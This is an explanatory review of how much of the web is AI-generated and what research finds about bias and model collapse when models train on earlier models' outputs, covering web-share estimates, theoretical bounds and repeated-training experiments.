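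*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive to study newly published English-language sites, taking one page from each. By mid-2025, about 35% of new sites were AI-generated or AI-assisted, according to a commercial version of the AI-text detector Pangram.

For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages of all ages from Common Crawl. The open Pangram AI-text detector flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026, but 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Pew says only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and these are not a random subset of the web.

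| Study | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in the August 2026 snapshot | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages in the same snapshot | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages from July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites by mid-2025, one page each | 35% |
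| He and colleagues | New English sites in January–July 2026, mostly machine-written | 20.9% |
| He and colleagues | All English sites in their 2020–2026 sample, mostly machine-written | 7.3% |

The age of the content explains much of the spread in estimates. An archive full of old pages takes years to reflect what people publish now, so its overall share of AI content could keep rising even if the share among new pages stopped growing. The definition of AI content also matters. Visokay and colleagues count a human article with AI edits, but He and colleagues don't count a site full of such articles.

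Neither difference explains why Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 32.8% of English pages while Bestvater and colleagues at Pew found it on 10%. Both teams used the same open detector, on snapshots a month apart. The Pew study did not correct for detector error, but doing so would raise its figure only to about 13%, if the detector caught 72.5% of AI pages and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, which is roughly the rate at which it flagged pages from before ChatGPT. The rest of the gap probably comes from different thresholds for flagging a page, the exclusion of short pages and the way each team extracted the text. Until someone applies both methods to the same pages, a range of 10% to 33% for existing English pages is safer than either figure.

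### What survives filtering

Common Crawl is raw material, and developers discard most of it. The first filters for *Olmo 3* removed 76% of the collected pages, and a language filter removed another 2.5%. The AI share of the remaining text depends on whether AI pages pass more or less often than human ones. If *a* is the AI share before filtering and *r* is the pass rate of AI pages divided by that of human pages, then

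AI share after filtering = *ar* / (*ar* + 1 − *a*).

A starting share of 24% falls to 14% if AI pages pass half as often as human pages, and rises to 39% if they pass twice as often. Web surveys do not measure *r*, but research on filters gives some indication of it.

Filters are good at removing nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) followed pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of Markov text. This is gibberish made without a language model, by a program that picks each word based on the few words before it. A reconstruction of the filters behind FineWeb, a public training collection, kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages, and a search of more than 443 million FineWeb documents found one of them. Pages from published poisoning attacks, which plant misleading text to corrupt a model, passed about as often as their clean counterparts. Fluent AI text is probably filtered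 more like the poisoned pages than the gibberish, since the filters mostly check surface features of a text.

One common filter uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) describes a version that flags documents whose perplexity is more than two standard deviations from the average. This catches gibberish, but AI text would have to be exceptionally predictable to be flagged. He et al. provide more direct evidence that AI pages can pass filtering. They screened pages with a quality filter built for training data, and every machine-written site they counted had at least 15 pages that passed.

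Some filters may even favour AI text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) explains that quality classifiers keep the web pages that most resemble a reference set, which a language model may have written. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes such a classifier, trained partly on synthetic text and partly on documents that a model had rated as educational. Earlier models can therefore influence which human writing goes into a later model's training data, even if none of their own text does. In the first stage of training, *IMU-1* kept synthetic textbooks that scored above 2.0 on an educational scale from 0 to 5, while web pages had to score above 2.75.

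Developers may come to filter less. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on unfiltered web text than on text passed through any of five filters. But the web text predated ChatGPT, so the result might not hold for a web where a quarter of the text is AI-generated.

Other factors lower the AI share of a real training set. Many sets combine snapshots from several years, and snapshots from before 2023 contain almost no AI text. Developers also add code and reference works, and may give extra weight to well-known sites, where AI text is less common. But the surveys leave out most large social media platforms and short posts. They also leave out all images, so they can't measure how many skewed pictures return to the training data of image generators.

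### Is AI text more biased than the text it replaces?

No matter how much of it there is, AI text changes the average bias of web text only if it is more or less biased than human text on average. If human text has an average bias of *h*, AI text has an average bias of *m*, and AI text makes up a share *a* of the web, the average changes by *a* × (*m* − *h*).

Dolezal and colleagues compared the content of AI pages and other pages, though they did not measure social bias or toxicity. AI pages scored 0.70 on a scale of positive sentiment, and other pages scored 0.34. AI pages were also 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were. In months with more AI text, the whole sample was more uniform and more positive, but anything else that changed steadily over those years would show the same correlation. The researchers found no significant link between the amount of AI text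 and factual errors.

AI text may make the web less toxic, because cheerful text probably contains fewer insults. But it could still carry the covert biases that post-training leaves in place. For example, a friendly article can give women and men different career advice. AI text's greater uniformity might make this worse by repeating the same associations across many sites.

People don't publish a random sample of model outputs, so the topics of the published ones matter too. He and colleagues found a clear financial motive behind 79.6% of the machine-written sites in their Common Crawl sample, compared with 59.9% of the other sites. Many of the machine-written sites belonged to businesses such as plumbers and heating contractors, whose pages may contain little about gender or race. Where AI only edited a page, most of the opinions are presumably still the human author's.

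The strength of the feedback loop depends partly on how much of a rise in output bias reaches the next training set. If AI pages make up 24% of that set and each carries the full rise, a one-unit rise in output bias raises the set's average bias by 0.24 units. Edited pages, older snapshots and harmless topics all lower the real figure, but it could be much higher for a narrow subject. One owner ran 18 machine-written sites with more than 290,000 posts in total, each site devoted to a single keyword such as eggs.

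## What does theory predict when models learn from model outputs?

In mathematical models of repeated training, bias can level off, keep growing or drift at random over many generations. The outcome depends mainly on how much human data each generation adds and how the AI model turns its probabilities into outputs. These mathematical models cannot supply real-world numbers.

### A limit on bias amplification

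*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) analyses models that label or complete existing material, for example by tagging photographs or finishing sentences. The first model learns only from human-made examples. In each later round, people add *m* new examples and the current model adds *k*. The developer then trains a new model on these and all the earlier examples.

A training method is uniformly faithful with error δ if, on average, a model's bias differs by at most δ from the bias of the data it learned from, whatever mixture of labels those data contain. Taori and Hashimoto measure bias amplification as the gap between the bias of the original human examples and that of the current model. They prove that if δ does not grow as the pool gets larger, then in every round

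bias amplification ≤ ((*m* + *k*) / *m*) × δ.

With equal amounts of human and model data, amplification cannot exceed twice δ. With four model examples for each human one, the limit is five times δ.

The factor follows from a short calculation. Let *s* be the model's share of new data, *k*/(*m* + *k*), and let *D* be the long-run amplification. Human examples dilute the model's bias, so the pool's bias exceeds the human level by at most *sD*. The next model adds at most δ, so *D* ≤ *sD* + δ, which gives the bound *D* ≤ δ/(1 − *s*). This has the same form as *b*/(1 − *g*), with δ as the constant source and the model's share of new data as the gain. As long as people keep adding some data, the gain stays below 1 and the bias levels off.

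If 35% of new text comes from models, as Dolezal and colleagues estimated for new English-language websites, the factor is about 1.5. The comparison is rough because Taori and Hashimoto assume that human data never change and that models don't influence which photographs people take or which sentences they start.

### Sampling against the likeliest word

The size of δ depends largely on how the model chooses its outputs. In the earlier example, 70% of the nurses in the text are women. If the model samples words in proportion to their probabilities, its own text keeps that share on average and leaves the pool unchanged. Always choosing the most likely word raises the share in the model's text to 100%.

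If each round adds equal amounts of human text, at 70%, and text from a model that always picks the likeliest word, at 100%, the new material averages 85% and the pool moves towards that figure. If the pool starts with 10,000 mentions of nurses at 70% and gains 1,000 of each kind per round, it reaches 72.5% after one round, 80% after ten and about 84% after a hundred.

In this case, the model's outputs are completely one-sided from the start, so feedback makes the pool worse but not the outputs. Feedback affects outputs more when a model exaggerates only moderately. A temperature of 0.5, for example, turns a 70% share into 84%. The first model's text then raises the share in the pool, the next model exaggerates that higher share, and the outputs eventually settle at 96%.

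| How the model chooses words | Women among nurses, first model | Pool in the long run | Outputs in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling in proportion to probability | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 | 84% | 83% | 96% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 85% | 100% |

The bound is fairly tight for the middle row. At that temperature a model never exaggerates a share by more than 15 percentage points, so the limit is 30 points, and the actual amplification is 26 points. The bound is useless for the bottom row, because always choosing the most likely word can turn 51% into 100%, so δ is close to 50 points and the limit is close to 100.

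Some systems that always choose the top answer still behave like samplers. Taori and Hashimoto draw on a conjecture that when a classifier has fitted its training data exactly but cannot tell two kinds of case apart, its answers tend to reproduce the mixture of labels in that data. Beam search, which looks for the most probable whole passage, lacks this protection against amplifying bias, and its amplification exceeded the bound in one of their tests.

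### Why rare cases disappear first

Sampling preserves a 70% share only on average. In any single round, the share can rise or fall by chance, and if the next model trains only on that round's output, nothing moves it back toward 70%.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation's outputs pollute the training data of the next. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its outputs barely resemble the original data and often vary much less. The main cause is that each model learns from a limited sample of data, but errors also arise when models are too simple to represent the data or training is imperfect.

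Shumailov and colleagues isolate the effect of limited samples by imagining a model that copies the frequencies in its data perfectly. Each generation trains on *M* samples from the previous model and nothing else. A case with probability *q* is missing from all of them with probability

(1 − *q*)^*M*.

With a training set of 1,000 texts, a dialect that appears in one text in 1,000 has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation, compared with about 0.004% for a dialect that appears in one text in 100. A dialect that vanishes cannot return, because no later training set contains it. Minority groups can therefore disappear first, even without any prejudice in the model, because the data contain fewer examples of them.

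If the process continues long enough, only one case is left, and each case's chance of being the one left equals its original share. In the nurse example, there is a 70% chance that all the nurses end up as women and a 30% chance that they all end up as men. The average share of women over many runs stays at 70%, so the average doesn't show that every run ends with only women or only men.

For common cases, however, this drift is very slow. A standard measure of remaining variety, the share of women times the share of men, loses on average 1/*M* of its value each generation. With *M* = 1,000 mentions of nurses in each training set, halving it would take about 690 generations. Chance alone therefore seriously threatens rare dialects and small groups but hardly affects a widespread stereotype.

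Sampling that favours typical outputs speeds up the loss of variety. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied image generators and a simple bell-curve model. They represented the preference for typical, good-looking outputs by a factor λ that multiplies the variance of the samples. With λ = 1, meaning no such preference, the average still wanders and the variance eventually shrinks to zero. With λ = 0.8, an average of about 11% of the original variance is left after ten generations. Individual outputs can remain good, so the loss of variety is easy to overlook.

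### Replacing or accumulating data

In these closed loops, each training set replaces the last. Web archives keep their old pages, so real training data tend to accumulate instead. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two arrangements in linear regression, a method that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The first model learns from *T* real examples with *d* input variables and noise of variance σ². Its expected error is

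*E* = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1).

Each later generation produces another *T* synthetic examples. After *n* generations, the expected errors are

replacing the data: *E* × *n*

accumulating the data: *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), which is always below 1.65 × *E*.

After ten generations, the error is ten times the original when new data replace the old and 1.55 times when they accumulate. With accumulation, the examples from generation *i* make up only 1/*i* of the training set when they are added. Their noise therefore adds to the squared error in proportion to 1/*i*², and the sum of these contributions is finite.

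People add no new data in this version, so after 100 generations only 1% of the pool is real, but the error still stays below the limit. More data alone would not be enough, because the error grows slowly but without limit if each generation trains on an ever larger set that comes entirely from the latest model.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar contrast in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. Prediction error rose over the generations when new synthetic data replaced the old data, but not when the new data were added to the old. The starting data were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" text was synthetic. An image generator's error rose slowly even when data accumulated. Its faces still varied in major ways such as gender but lost details such as glasses. Keeping old data may therefore protect large groups better than rare features.

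Alemohammad and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that a fixed set of real data only delays decline. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as decline. Alemohammad and colleagues include any growing distance from the real data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues include only errors that grow without limit. An error that climbs towards 1.65 times its starting value meets only the first definition. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone.

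Fresh human data help more. Alemohammad and colleagues found that when each generation received enough new real examples, quality and variety stopped declining, and the final state did not depend on the first model. Small amounts of synthetic data also improved the results. In their bell-curve model with λ below 1, however, the tolerable ratio of synthetic to real data shrank as the amount of real data grew. A developer with a huge human dataset would therefore benefit little from adding synthetic samples of this kind and would run a greater risk of making the model worse.

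### Guarantees for contaminated data

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, prove a more general result for data that both accumulate and receive fresh human material. Each round adds human and synthetic examples in a fixed ratio, with a fraction α of them human, and the developer trains on everything collected so far. The distance between the model's outputs and the human data after *t* rounds is then at most a constant times

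*t*^(−min(*p*, α)),

apart from a logarithmic factor when *p* and α are equal. Here *p* describes how quickly the same training method would improve on clean data. With *n* clean examples, its error would be proportional to *n*^(−*p*) at worst.

Suppose *p* is 0.5. As long as more than half of the new data are human, contamination does not worsen the guaranteed convergence rate, and halving the error takes four times as many rounds. If only 20% are human, halving the error takes 32 times as many. The model still converges on the human data, but a developer might never run enough rounds to benefit.

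The proof assumes that the training method learns at rate *p* from any distribution in a broad class, including mixtures of human and model data, and that the measure of distance behaves regularly when distributions are mixed. The set-up also requires synthetic examples to be independent random samples from the latest model, which excludes a model that always chooses the most likely word. The nurse example has such a model, and its pool reaches 85% and stays there even though half of all new text is human.

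Wang, Niu and Li show that if the human data have a constant bias, models converge on the biased version, so convergence on human data does not guarantee fairness. Removing the bias requires human data that become less biased over time, at some steady rate. The biases of early models then fade as less biased data accumulate.

### How bias can grow without collapse

A model can produce fluent, varied text and still become more biased. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation based on how training changes a model's parameters, the numbers it learns. They divide the parameters into an unbiased part and a part that points in a single "bias direction". Each training step moves the parameters in a direction that reduces prediction error. If that movement is partly in the direction of the existing bias, the bias grows.

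Larger samples do not prevent bias from growing. They make the model less likely to lose rare cases, and so less likely to collapse, but each training step can still push it toward the bias. In one experiment with GPT-2, keeping some real articles in each round prevented collapse, but political bias continued to rise. The real articles all had the same political leaning, so they reinforced the bias while maintaining the quality of the text.

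Wang, Wu and colleagues illustrate the argument with a simulation that uses 100,000 samples per round, enough to make sampling error negligible. A model first learns a lopsided distribution with an average of 0.6, then trains on data from a symmetrical one with an average of 0.5. In every round, they give more weight to examples to which the previous model assigned a high probability. Over ten rounds, the distribution moves towards 0.6 and becomes steadily narrower. Without the weights, it stays close to the symmetrical one.

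This result depends entirely on the weights. If they equal the previous model's probability densities, each later round has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The simulation shows that bias can grow without sampling error once training favours what a model already finds likely, but that preference is an assumption, not derived from ordinary training. The single bias direction is also a simplification, which the paper presents as an intuition.

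Their GPT-2 models also generated text deterministically, without random sampling. Taori and Hashimoto's theory predicts the least protection against growing bias for this kind of output. Some of the growth in bias may therefore come from the generation method, and random sampling might reduce it.

### When users choose which outputs survive

The theories so far treat published outputs as everything a model produces, or a random sample of it. Real users discard most outputs and publish the ones they like. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, represent this by a user who sees *K* candidates and keeps one. If *r*(*x*) is the user's score for output *x*, then

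probability of keeping *x* = *e*^*r*(*x*) / (sum of *e*^*r* over all *K* candidates).

When the next model trains only on the kept outputs, the average value of *e*^*r*, where *r* is an output's score, rises in every round in which the scores differ. The rise is at least proportional to how much *e*^*r* varies between outputs. In the long run, only the outputs with the highest score remain. This happens even if nobody trains the model on ratings. With many candidates, repeated selection has the same effect as post-training on human preferences, and the pull towards those preferences gets stronger with each round.

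Even a weak user preference is enough to make one group dominate a model's outputs after repeated training. Suppose an image generator draws equal numbers of male and female engineers and shows users two pictures at a time. When the pictures differ in gender, users keep the picture of the man 55% of the time. If each new model trains only on the pictures users kept from the previous one, the share of men rises to 52.5% after one round, 73% after ten and 89% after twenty, and keeps rising towards 100%.

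Including human-made data makes the drift much smaller. If half of each training set consists of human-made pictures with an even split, the share of men in the engineer example settles at about 52.5%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the drift is limited if there are fewer than 1/(*K* − 1) curated examples for each real one, where *K* is the number of candidates a user chooses from. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, offers four candidates, so curated pictures would have to make up less than a quarter of the data to meet this condition. The condition is cautious, since the engineer example falls just outside it and still drifts by only 2.5 points.

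Selection can skew the mix of groups even if nobody selects by group. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues kept the generated pictures that a classifier recognised with most confidence. The classifier found some of the ten kinds of object easier to recognise than others, and the shares of the ten kinds became more and more unequal. When the researchers mixed in real pictures, the shares stayed roughly even. Users who pick the most polished portrait could similarly favour the groups that the generator draws best.

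Curation can also reduce bias, if users prefer the less biased output and can recognise it. Whether it reduces or increases bias depends on who chooses. According to documentation cited by Ferbach and colleagues, the raters for one collection of AI images were mostly from Western, educated and rich societies. If users who object to a bias leave, their choices no longer counteract it.

### Preferences that follow the model

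Ferbach and colleagues assume that users' tastes never change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that users gradually come to prefer what they see. After each round, users' preferences move part of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs, and these updated preferences determine which outputs they keep next.

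If users' tastes are fixed, their favourite output eventually wins, but if their tastes change, almost any output with a large enough initial advantage can win. Wei, Xie and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". For every possible output there is a stable end state in which the model produces only that output and users have learned to prefer it, provided that no other output has the same features. This formalises the loop that Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe, in which users adopt a model's bias and pass it on.

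Adding enough reference data in each round removes the lock-in. The system then has a single end state, whatever the initial model and preferences, and a developer can influence that state by choosing the reference data. The proven requirement may be very strict, though. For moderately selective users, the proof uses a constant of about 139 for how strongly one round can magnify a difference. That constant alone would limit curated synthetic data to less than 1% of the training set. The real limit could be much higher, because the proof relies on worst cases.

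### Several models at once

Models also learn from each other's outputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, show that when this happens, careful selection for one model can make that model worse by its own users' standards. In their example, a text model captions images and an image model draws from captions, each training on the other's outputs.

In a simplified version, caption curators raise a quality that users want by one unit and, as a side effect, lower a second quality by one unit. The image model turns each unit of the second quality into 1.5 units of the first, so the drop in the second quality lowers the wanted quality by 1.5 units. The next captions copy the images, and the wanted quality ends half a unit lower than it began.

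The published example also gives −0.5, but with its numbers, repeated training would move the models away from the balance point. In the simplified version the models do settle, so backfiring is possible, though it is less clear how common such strong side effects are. Zhang and colleagues also prove that with enough real data the two models settle at a single balance point. There, their difference from models trained only on real data grows at most in proportion to the synthetic share.

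Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, extend the analysis to any number of models. Each model has an amplification factor, which measures how strongly it responds to a small change in the synthetic data it receives. The strength of the connection from a source to a model is the model's amplification factor multiplied by the share of its synthetic data that comes from that source. The network is stable near a balance point if the largest growth factor of the matrix of connections is below 1.

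When two models take all their synthetic data from each other, the stability condition depends on the product of their factors. If one has a factor of 1.2 and the other 0.5, the product is 0.6 and disturbances die out, although the first model alone would amplify them. If the factors are 1.2 and 0.9, the product is 1.08 and stability is no longer guaranteed. One developer's clean data can therefore compensate for another's carelessness, up to a point. The proof assumes that a balance point exists and that the models start near it.

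Wei, Zhang and Zhang find that sharing synthetic data also makes models with different human data more alike, by an amount that depends on which models learn from which. A bias in one company's data could therefore spread in a weaker form to its competitors' models, and users who switched models to avoid it might still encounter some of it.

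## What have repeated-training experiments found?

Several research groups have tested these predictions on chains of small models, in which each model learns from text, images or labels that an earlier one produced. Bias rose in most of the chains, often fastest in the first round, but it stayed flat or fell in some.

### Gender gaps in biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 short human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which the researchers used for further training, and the cycle ran for five rounds.

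In the seeded version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of each human biography, so on average it wrote only about 52% of the text. In the few-shot version, it wrote whole biographies after reading three human examples. Training was either recursive, with each round continuing from the latest model, or iterative, with each round starting from the same early model.

To measure bias, the researchers gave the model human biographies it had not trained on and had it choose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. They then compared its accuracy for men and women in each profession:

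gap = √(average over professions of (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)²).

The table shows the gap in percentage points. In the last column, a control, the researchers kept training on the original human biographies.

| Further rounds | Seeded, recursive | Few-shot, recursive | Seeded, iterative | Few-shot, iterative | Human text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 |
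| 1 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 17.51 | 16.39 | 12.57 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 17.40 | 16.44 | 11.31 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 14.15 | 18.15 | 12.44 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 18.34 | 19.66 | 12.57 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 13.45 | 17.92 | 18.90 | – |

The gap was above its starting level in all 20 rounds with model-written text and below it in all four rounds with human text, so repeated training alone does not explain the rise. Most of the rise came in the first round. Averaged over the four versions, the gap grew by 3.3 points in that round and by 0.9 points over the next four. Without the few-shot recursive version, whose model deteriorated badly, the figures are 3.4 and 2.2 points. The loop's effect seems to level off rather than keep compounding, although five rounds are too few to be sure.

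A few professions have a large effect on the results because squaring gives large differences extra weight. In the seeded recursive version, nurses and attorneys account for about two thirds of the increase in the squared gap. The model began 9 points better at recognising female nurses than male ones and ended 43 points better. For attorneys, men's advantage grew from 21 points to 49. Both changes follow familiar stereotypes, but the gaps for other professions changed erratically. For people who work as models, a 21-point advantage for women in round four became a 24-point advantage for men in round five.

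The team's other bias measures gave conflicting results. CrowS-Pairs tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a minimally different one. The seeded recursive model did so for 57.8% of pairs at the start, 61.3% after one round and 55.6% after five. But its score doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 on SoFA, which measures how much the probability of a stereotype varies with the gender it mentions.

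### Does bias rise before quality falls?

Proskurina and colleagues call their result "fairness collapse" and claim that it comes before any serious loss of quality. In the seeded recursive version, for example, perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55 while the gender gap widened. If they are right, a developer who watched only the usual quality measures would miss the collapse.

But they measured perplexity on the text that each round's model had just trained on. Model-written text is often easier to predict, and perplexity also improved in the human-only control, where the model trained on the same biographies repeatedly. A medical experiment shows how misleading this measure can be. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found that models became more confident about their own synthetic notes with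 each generation, while perplexity on real clinical notes rose from 17 to 787 in four generations.

The biography experiment measures quality better, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. In the first seeded recursive round, the MMLU score fell only slightly, from 42.14 to 41.97, while the gender gap grew by 2.7 points. This supports the claim. But the score had dropped to 35.54 by the third round and ended at 32.08, and the largest jump in the gap came only after the third round.

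After four further rounds of training on human biographies, the control model's MMLU score was 34.57, almost as low as the seeded recursive model's 33.82 after four rounds. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from repeatedly training a small model on short biographies, whether people or a model wrote them. This means MMLU scores don't reliably show when synthetic text damages a model, or whether bias appears before the damage.

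A severe loss of quality may also hide bias. The few-shot recursive model ended with an MMLU score of 24.63, about what guessing would achieve on four-option questions. Its accuracy at choosing professions fell from 80% to 72%, and its gender gap shrank from a peak of 18.82 to 13.45. Random guessing would produce no gender gap, so the gap may have shrunk only because the model got worse.

### Political slant in news articles

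Wang, Wu and colleagues developed their theory of a "bias direction" from an experiment in which they trained GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. A separate classifier labelled the political leaning of what the models wrote. Before training on these articles, 46.8% of GPT-2's continuations were right-leaning, and afterwards 53.7% were. The researchers trained each later model only on articles written by its predecessor, and the right-leaning share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation before stabilising. Centrist articles remained at about 35%, so right-leaning articles mainly replaced left-leaning ones.

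The researchers followed one article about Donald Trump's immigration policy through the generations. The original discussed his electoral dilemma, but by the fourth generation the text mostly praised his character. The first model had already replaced "undocumented immigrant" with "illegal immigrants" before any training on synthetic text, so the loop cannot have caused that change.

Text quality fell throughout, and by the tenth generation the articles were largely incoherent. The classifier was trained on human journalism, so its labels for the late generations are less reliable than those for the early ones. When the researchers kept 10% of the human articles in each round, the text stayed readable and the right-leaning share fell to 41.9%.

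In the chain where all the human articles had the same leaning, that leaning was centrist, and the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even though each round kept 10% of those articles. Wang, Wu and colleagues treat this as bias amplification. However, every round added more centrist articles. A model that exactly reproduced the mix in its training data would have reached about 90% after ten rounds:

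100 − 27.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 90.6.

The increase is therefore no larger than faithful copying would produce, and the outputs never became more centrist than the human articles. This chain is better evidence that bias in human data reappears in the models than that the models add to it.

### Retraining, fine-tuning and departing users

A more recent experiment uses larger models and a better control. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of updating a model. Retraining starts each generation from the base model, while incremental fine-tuning starts from the previous generation's parameters. "Performative" means that a model's behaviour changes the data it later receives, for example because badly served users leave.

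One of their tasks was again to continue American news articles, with 5,000 examples per round and three further generations. To simulate users leaving, the researchers reduced the share of prompts from the disadvantaged group, in this case left-leaning articles, from 40% to 22%. As a control, they ran the same schedule with human-written continuations. The table shows the share of outputs that leaned right from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

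| Method | Start | After three rounds of model text | After three rounds of human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental fine-tuning | 55.9% | 71.4% | 59.8% |
| Retraining | 55.9% | 64.9% | 60.9% |

Part of the increase occurred even with human text, because the prompts became more right-leaning. Model text added a further 11.6 points under incremental fine-tuning and 4.0 points under retraining. How a developer updates a model may thus matter as much as the text used to train it. Pretraining a new model from scratch resembles the retraining case, while repeatedly post-training the same model resembles the incremental one.

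In the incremental version, the model's MMLU score fell slightly, from 58.2% to 56.5%. This is better evidence than the biography experiment that bias can rise while general knowledge stays nearly intact. But the text got worse in the first round, when its score on an automatic gibberish test dropped from 2.54 to 2.28 (3 means clean text).

Simulating the departure of users added little to the political slant. In a test with the older Llama 2 7B, the right-leaning share rose from 58.0% to 74.0% when the left-leaning share of prompts shrank, and to 74.6% when the left-leaning share of prompts stayed at 40%. A third version, which also kept the share of prompts fixed but reused the same prompts in every round, reached 70.6%. Wang, Cai and colleagues conclude that departing users speed up the growth of bias in fine-tuning, but they base this mainly on the comparison with the third version. New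 prompts could explain that difference just as well.

When the researchers started with only 20% left-leaning prompts, shrinking that share did lead to a higher final figure than keeping it constant (69.3% compared with 67.8%). This chain began at 64.2%, so a more biased starting point led to a smaller rise. In another task, models learned to favour factual answers over creative ones, and the preference grew faster when creative prompts were gradually removed. But the raw scores all lay between 0.4 and 0.6, and the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, which makes the changes look larger.

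### Image labels and disappearing groups

Taori and Hashimoto tested their limit on bias amplification with a model that labels what people in photographs are doing and whether they are men or women. For activities that the human labels associated mostly with women, such as cooking, 70% of the human labels were "woman", compared with about 90% of the first model's labels. Over 16 rounds, each adding 5,000 images to an initial 50,000, the model's figure rose to 95% when it labelled half of the new images and to 97% when it labelled four fifths. For activities associated with men, the labels shifted towards "man" just as quickly.

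The first model therefore added about 20 points to the human bias, and all the later feedback added another five to seven. The figure cannot exceed 100%, so it had little room left to grow. In an easier test, where half the pictures showed dogs, about 90 rounds of feedback raised the model's share of "dog" labels by only 0.3 to 0.8 points.

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) built chains of image generators and chains of classifiers, with each classifier learning from the previous one's labels. Their simplest data were pictures of digits in two colours, which represented a majority and a minority group. After 40 generations, the classifiers' accuracy had fallen by 10 to 15 percentage points. In one dataset, two measures of unfair treatment had also risen by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

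They also found that an evaluator without the original data would notice almost nothing wrong. Each classifier seemed nearly 100% accurate and almost perfectly fair when judged against its predecessor's labels, because the errors had become part of those labels.

When generators were trained entirely on synthetic faces, the outcome depended on the dataset. For CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs, the smaller gender group eventually fell to 0% of the generated images. For FairFace, which was designed to balance racial groups, the images deteriorated badly but the groups stayed balanced. With one set of digits, the images converged on a shape like an 8 while both colour groups remained about equally common, which shows that models can lose nearly all the information in their data without erasing a minority.

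Wyllie and colleagues also simulated users leaving by adding real data whose mix of groups and labels followed the previous classifier's predictions. When real data made up half of the training set, it slowed the decline considerably, even though the simulation could make that data less representative.

### Rare findings in medical reports

The loss of rare cases is easier to picture in medical records than in coloured digits. He, Xiang and colleagues trained GPT-2 and the larger Qwen3-8B on several kinds of clinical text, including 216,307 radiology reports, and then on synthetic text for four generations. For each generation, they started again from the original model and trained it only on the previous model's output.

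By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures appeared in 0% of the sampled radiology reports. The reports' vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and 95% of the reports followed one narrow template. Pneumonia, an enlarged heart and effusion (a build-up of fluid) remained common diagnoses, although the paper's abstract lists effusions among the findings that vanished. The abstract also reports that the patients in synthetic records became disproportionately middle-aged men, and that the rate at which models falsely reassured patients tripled to 40%.

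Sampling error probably does not explain this loss. If a finding occurs in one report in 1,000, a set of 216,307 reports should contain about 216 examples, far too many to disappear by chance in a single generation. The sharp fall in vocabulary suggests that the models were strongly biased toward typical text, and theory predicts that such a bias removes rare cases much faster than sampling error does.

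In notes on glaucoma patients, Qwen3-8B's vocabulary grew from 11,195 to 37,456 words as irrelevant words entered the notes, while terms for distinguishing types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. A developer who checked only vocabulary size would have seen an improvement.

These results concern diseases more than social groups, and the conditions were severe, since no real report entered any generation after the first.

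### Experiments in which bias did not grow

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, provide the most direct evidence against uniform amplification. They replaced increasing shares of the photographs in two large captioned collections, COCO and CC3M, with counterparts made by Stable Diffusion. They examined how this affected gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone bias in models trained on the mixture. The effects differed between attributes and between the two collections, and bias did not consistently increase with the share of generated images.

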